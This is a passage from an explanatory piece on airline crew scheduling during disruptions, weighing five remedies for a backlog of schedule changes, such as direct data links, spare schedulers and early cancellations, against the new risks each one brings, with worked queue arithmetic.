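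An airline could prepare for this by keeping each crew with one aircraft for as much of the day as possible, so that a cancellation separates fewer people from their next flight. It could also let local managers assign a rested, qualified crew to a waiting aircraft when they can't reach the central schedulers. But crews reach their legal limits before aircraft do, so keeping the two together takes more people. Local managers may also use a crew that another airport needs more, and they still have to report what they did. According to the same research, closely integrated plans do make better use of scarce people and equipment.

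### Five remedies and their risks

The table applies five possible remedies to the original queue, without the extra calls.

| Remedy | Effect on the queue | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| Direct data links | If half of the changes enter automatically, schedulers handle 60 an hour and no queue forms | One fault can stop or corrupt many updates at once |
| Self-reporting by crews | The same, if crews enter half of the changes themselves | Nobody questions a wrong or incomplete report |
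| A faster solver | The plan misses about 240 changes instead of 280 | New plans appear faster than people can check them |
| Spare schedulers | Four more people can keep up with 120 changes an hour | They may be out of practice when the company needs them |
| Cutting the workload early | Fewer changes arrive | The airline may cancel flights that it could have operated |

Direct links remove typing and waiting, but they also remove a chance for someone to notice a mistake. Suppose a program updates a crew's recorded location whenever their assigned aircraft lands. If a reserve crew flew the aircraft, the program will place the original crew in the wrong city, an error that a scheduler would have discovered by speaking to them. One fault can also affect many computers at once, as CrowdStrike's update did. An airline should therefore keep a second way to locate crews that doesn't depend on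 the same network, and practise using it.

Crew reports are less prone to that kind of error because people usually know which city they are in, but they may not know which other facts matter. A pilot might report being in Phoenix without mentioning that the hotel had no room and that the required rest never began. An electronic form can ask about rest, but a scheduler on the phone can also follow up on an unexpected answer. Such forms are probably best used for routine reports, so that callers with unusual problems can get through.

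A faster solver can make matters worse if the airline releases every new plan. A crew might receive three assignments in an hour and be on the way to the wrong gate when the last one arrives. MAPGEN's rule of changing the current plan as little as possible would help. The schedulers would also need to see which crews' locations were unconfirmed, so they could check those first.

Spare schedulers can ask questions and use judgment, but they have to arrive early. If four join after three hours, when 120 changes are waiting, the backlog stops growing but doesn't shrink until new changes come in more slowly. Companies may also be tempted to cut reserves in a good year. According to Semafor, Southwest eliminated 1,750 corporate and leadership jobs in 2025. After such cuts, a company that draws its emergency schedulers from other departments should check how many of them still work there.

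Of the five, only cutting the workload also frees crews and aircraft, which restores slack in the flying itself. But cancellations also create changes. Suppose the airline cancels a batch of flights after two hours, when 80 changes are waiting. This adds 100 changes at once but reduces new changes to 20 an hour afterward. The backlog of 180 clears in three hours, five hours after the trouble began. If the airline makes the same cut after six hours, it has 340 changes to clear and needs another five hours and forty minutes.

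Deciding to cut the schedule early is difficult because the storm may weaken. Suppose an early cut is certain to strand 5,000 passengers, while waiting strands 20,000 if the schedule collapses and nobody if it doesn't. The early cut strands fewer people on average if the chance of a collapse is above 25%. Managers can agree on a threshold like this before winter, when they have time to argue about it, but during the storm they will still need accurate reports to know whether the risk has reached it.
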